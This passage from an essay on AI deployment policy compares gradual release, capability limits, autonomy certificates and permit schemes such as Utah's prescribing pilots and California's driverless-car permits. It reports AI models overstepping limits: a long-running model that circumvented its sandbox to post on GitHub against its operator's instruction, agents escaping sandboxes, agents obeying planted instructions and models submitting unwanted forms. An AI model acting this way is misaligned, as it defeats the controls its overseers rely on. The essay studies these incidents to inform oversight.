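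If *f* is one half, this comes to 1 + 5 + 25 = 31. Under a delay, only the strong model gets the affordance. If developers learn nothing in the meantime, the damage is 100, and gradual release is much better. But they could study the fault in closed tests. If they have a probability *g* of fixing it that way, the expected damage is 100(1 − *g*), which is below 31 when *g* is above 69%. If developers never fix anything, gradual release causes 111 units of damage, compared with 100 for waiting.

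The case for gradual release therefore depends on how much release teaches developers that they couldn't have learned without it, and on whether they act on those lessons before the next model arrives. The example applies only if the strong model eventually gets the affordance, so it isn't an argument against a permanent ban.

### Did developers fix faults before the next step?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where gradual release largely worked as intended. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that could work for very long periods. The model turned out to be much more persistent than earlier ones. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox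 and then posted them on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

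This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for public release, because OpenAI found the faults through restricted use by its own staff. OpenAI published the account on July 20, one day after an alert led it to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. That later failure began in a test environment, which the new safeguards may not have covered.

The record on older faults is mixed:

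| Fault | Early warning | A later step | Had developers fixed it by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models submit real web forms | WebGPT paper, 2021 | Operator, January 2025 | No: confirmations replaced the limit on forms, and Claude models submitted unwanted forms in 2026 |
| Agents obey planted instructions | OpenAI's red teams, March 2023 | Agents in users' accounts, 2025 | No, although success rates in some coding tests were close to zero by August 2026 |
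| Code bypasses a sandbox | Self-Taught Optimizer, October 2023 | Long runs, 2025 and 2026 | No: agents escaped sandboxes several times in 2026 |
| People approve dangerous commands | Years of routine prompts in coding tools | Auto mode by default, August 2026 | Largely, for coding: the automated check caught far more than people did |

These four cases are not a random sample, and the public record is less likely to include faults that developers quietly fixed. The cases support the first half of the argument, since people noticed each problem while the damage was small or hypothetical. They give less support to the second half, because in three of the four, developers went on to the next step with the fault still present and tried to manage it there. Resistance to planted instructions improved partly through experience with real products, but this happened after those products had access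 to people's inboxes.

### Lines on capability only

Another position is that society should limit how capable models may become and leave affordances alone. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, and a government can find them. Affordances are easy to copy. BabyAGI was 105 lines of code, and a developer who wants an agent with a browser can download one. If OpenAI had refused to build Dots, its customers could have connected the same model to their email with OpenClaw.

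This is a strong objection to banning an affordance in one product, but some affordances are harder to copy than others. Any programmer can write a loop that calls a model repeatedly, but issuing a working Visa card requires a bank, and Morgan Stanley can block outside agents from its customers' accounts whatever software they run on.

Capability limits are also an imprecise way to control access. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* agreed that a pause would be a clearer line than a limit on tools, but expected it would have to last longer. A company that cannot safely give a model bank logins can still let it answer questions, but pausing the model prevents both uses. Many failures with accounts and payments also involve models far below a catastrophic capability threshold.

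### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues would use certificates to cap an agent's autonomy at one of their five levels. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent will not exceed a certain level. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.
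2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent behaves as described, the body issues the certificate. If not, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
4. When the tools or surroundings change, the developer applies again. Minor changes could get a faster review.

Under the fourth step, a new database tool could invalidate the certificate even if the model stayed the same, which most company policies and laws don't provide for.

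Feng and colleagues propose determining the level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a person on standby gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. An agent could need five rounds. On OSWorld, the computer-use test, which has 369 tasks, that would take 1,845 runs, 1,476 of them with someone on standby. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, which would usually reduce this to two or three rounds. They do not estimate a price or say who would pay.

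A developer that changes its tools every week would need a review every week, so the amount of review work would depend mostly on how many changes counted as minor. The test also doesn't reliably distinguish restraint from incompetence, because an agent might fail the first round either by properly stopping to ask permission or by going ahead without asking and getting the task wrong.

The certificates do improve on tests that measure only whether a model can finish a task alone. Feng and colleagues imagine two agents, one that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user to click "approve" first. A company might treat only the first as dangerous, although the risks are similar if users click without thinking. But a certificate wouldn't restrain anyone unless someone turned away agents without one. Banks and large websites could block such agents from their own systems. Feng and colleagues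 describe certificates mainly as information for developers, auditors and other agents.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah already makes decisions of this kind about AI in medicine. In autumn 2026 it began a pilot in which a system from the company Nolla Health can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physician oversight would change in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

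- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
- In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The system can prescribe only approved creams and similar treatments for adults without severe acne, and the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. The second stage removes the human approval required in the first, but the system's task stays the same. Coding agents crossed the same kind of threshold through a setting.

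According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot approve a pilot alone, because the agency that regulates the profession also has to sign. A company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but both bodies must agree to them, and the state publishes the result. Missing a benchmark "stops the advance". A licensed physician is responsible for every prescription, and the company must have insurance or insure itself before it enrols anyone. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

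Another pilot, by a company called Legion, has numerical gates, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They must then agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows nine. The second gate matters because a mediocre system can pass the first by luck. If physicians would disagree with 3% of a system's decisions in the long run, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first gate and almost no chance of passing the second. But by the second gate, patients are already receiving prescriptions that no physician has checked beforehand, and 1,250 cases are too few to reveal a very rare, serious error.

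Utah's gates have held a system back in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that after seven months, Doctronic was still in its first stage, with physicians reviewing every refill. Physicians had agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew a prescription, and when the first physician wanted more information, a second often agreed with the system. The state later raised the requirement for moving to the next stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines.

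The scheme also left out the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which complained in April 2026 that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" and let the pilot continue. The state has since set up a working group with the board. It is also unclear whether Utah's permission is enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

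### California's driverless cars

California requires a separate permit for each stage of introducing driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for offering the cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Each permit covers specific roads and conditions, so a company has to return to the regulator before operating beyond them.

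In August 2023, the commission let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, sell rides in San Francisco at all hours. On October 2, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Waymo kept its permits and continued operating.

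The permits did not prevent the accident, and regulators had expanded Cruise's service less than two months before it. But the state could take one company's cars off the road within weeks without banning the technology or waiting for a court. However, the state depended on honest reports from the company it was regulating, and AI developers' published safety policies have the same weakness.

### What makes these lines enforceable

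| Condition | Prescribing in Utah | Driverless cars in California | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity is illegal without permission | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| The permission covers a defined task | Refills from a list, or mild acne | Stated roads and conditions | The task is whatever the user asks |
| There is something to compare with | Physicians' decisions | Human drivers' crash rates | It differs for every task |
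| Someone can stop an unapproved system | Pharmacists | Police and the motor vehicle department | In some places, such as banks and card networks |
| Someone clearly answers for mistakes | The physician and the company | The permit holder | Often unclear |

The first condition matters most. A company may not prescribe drugs or run driverless cars until a regulator agrees, so the line stays in place if the regulator does nothing. A developer may add a browser to an agent unless a particular law forbids it, so lawmakers would have to act to prevent it. The bills before Congress would change this for the release of some models, but not for most new tools.

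The missing conditions are less of an obstacle for agents with narrow jobs. A bank can refuse an agent, count its transfers and identify the customer, so it could copy Utah's stages for agents that move money. Customers would confirm every transfer at first, and the bank would compare the transfers the agent proposed with those the customers accepted. It would remove the confirmation for small transfers to familiar recipients only after the agent had passed a published benchmark. This approach would not help with an agent that someone runs at home to write code.

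### Where the positions part

Utah uses both fixed lines and gradual release, so the two approaches are compatible, but their supporters can still disagree about whether the public has to take part in learning a system's risks. OpenAI's red teams found prompt injection in plugins before release, its staff found the faults in the long-running model, and Anthropic used hired testers to measure careless approvals. These cases suggest that closed tests and restricted use can reveal a lot. Defenders of gradual release can answer that the most useful tests relied on knowing how real customers behaved. Anthropic, for example, had 97% approval rates from actual users before it designed its experiment.

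People also disagree about whether restraint by one company changes what others do. OpenAI's delay of its first agents did not stop Anthropic from releasing computer use. The evidence favours those who doubt that restraint spreads for software that anyone can write, but less so where an agent needs cooperation from a bank, a card network or a pharmacy.

The last difference is over who bears the burden of proof when evidence is thin. The Beijing statement puts it on developers, while Brundage thought OpenAI was putting it on critics. OpenAI has accepted that its approach may have limits. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and *AI progress and recommendations* raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. To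 turn these statements into a fixed line, OpenAI would have to name a measurement that shows when the balance has shifted.

Who should bear the burden depends on how people weigh a lost benefit against a possible harm, so evidence cannot fully settle the question. Utah demands more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, a developer could reasonably learn by releasing an agent that edits files with saved earlier versions. The developer would need much stronger evidence before releasing an agent that can send money abroad or copy itself to other computers, because the first serious failure might be impossible to reverse.
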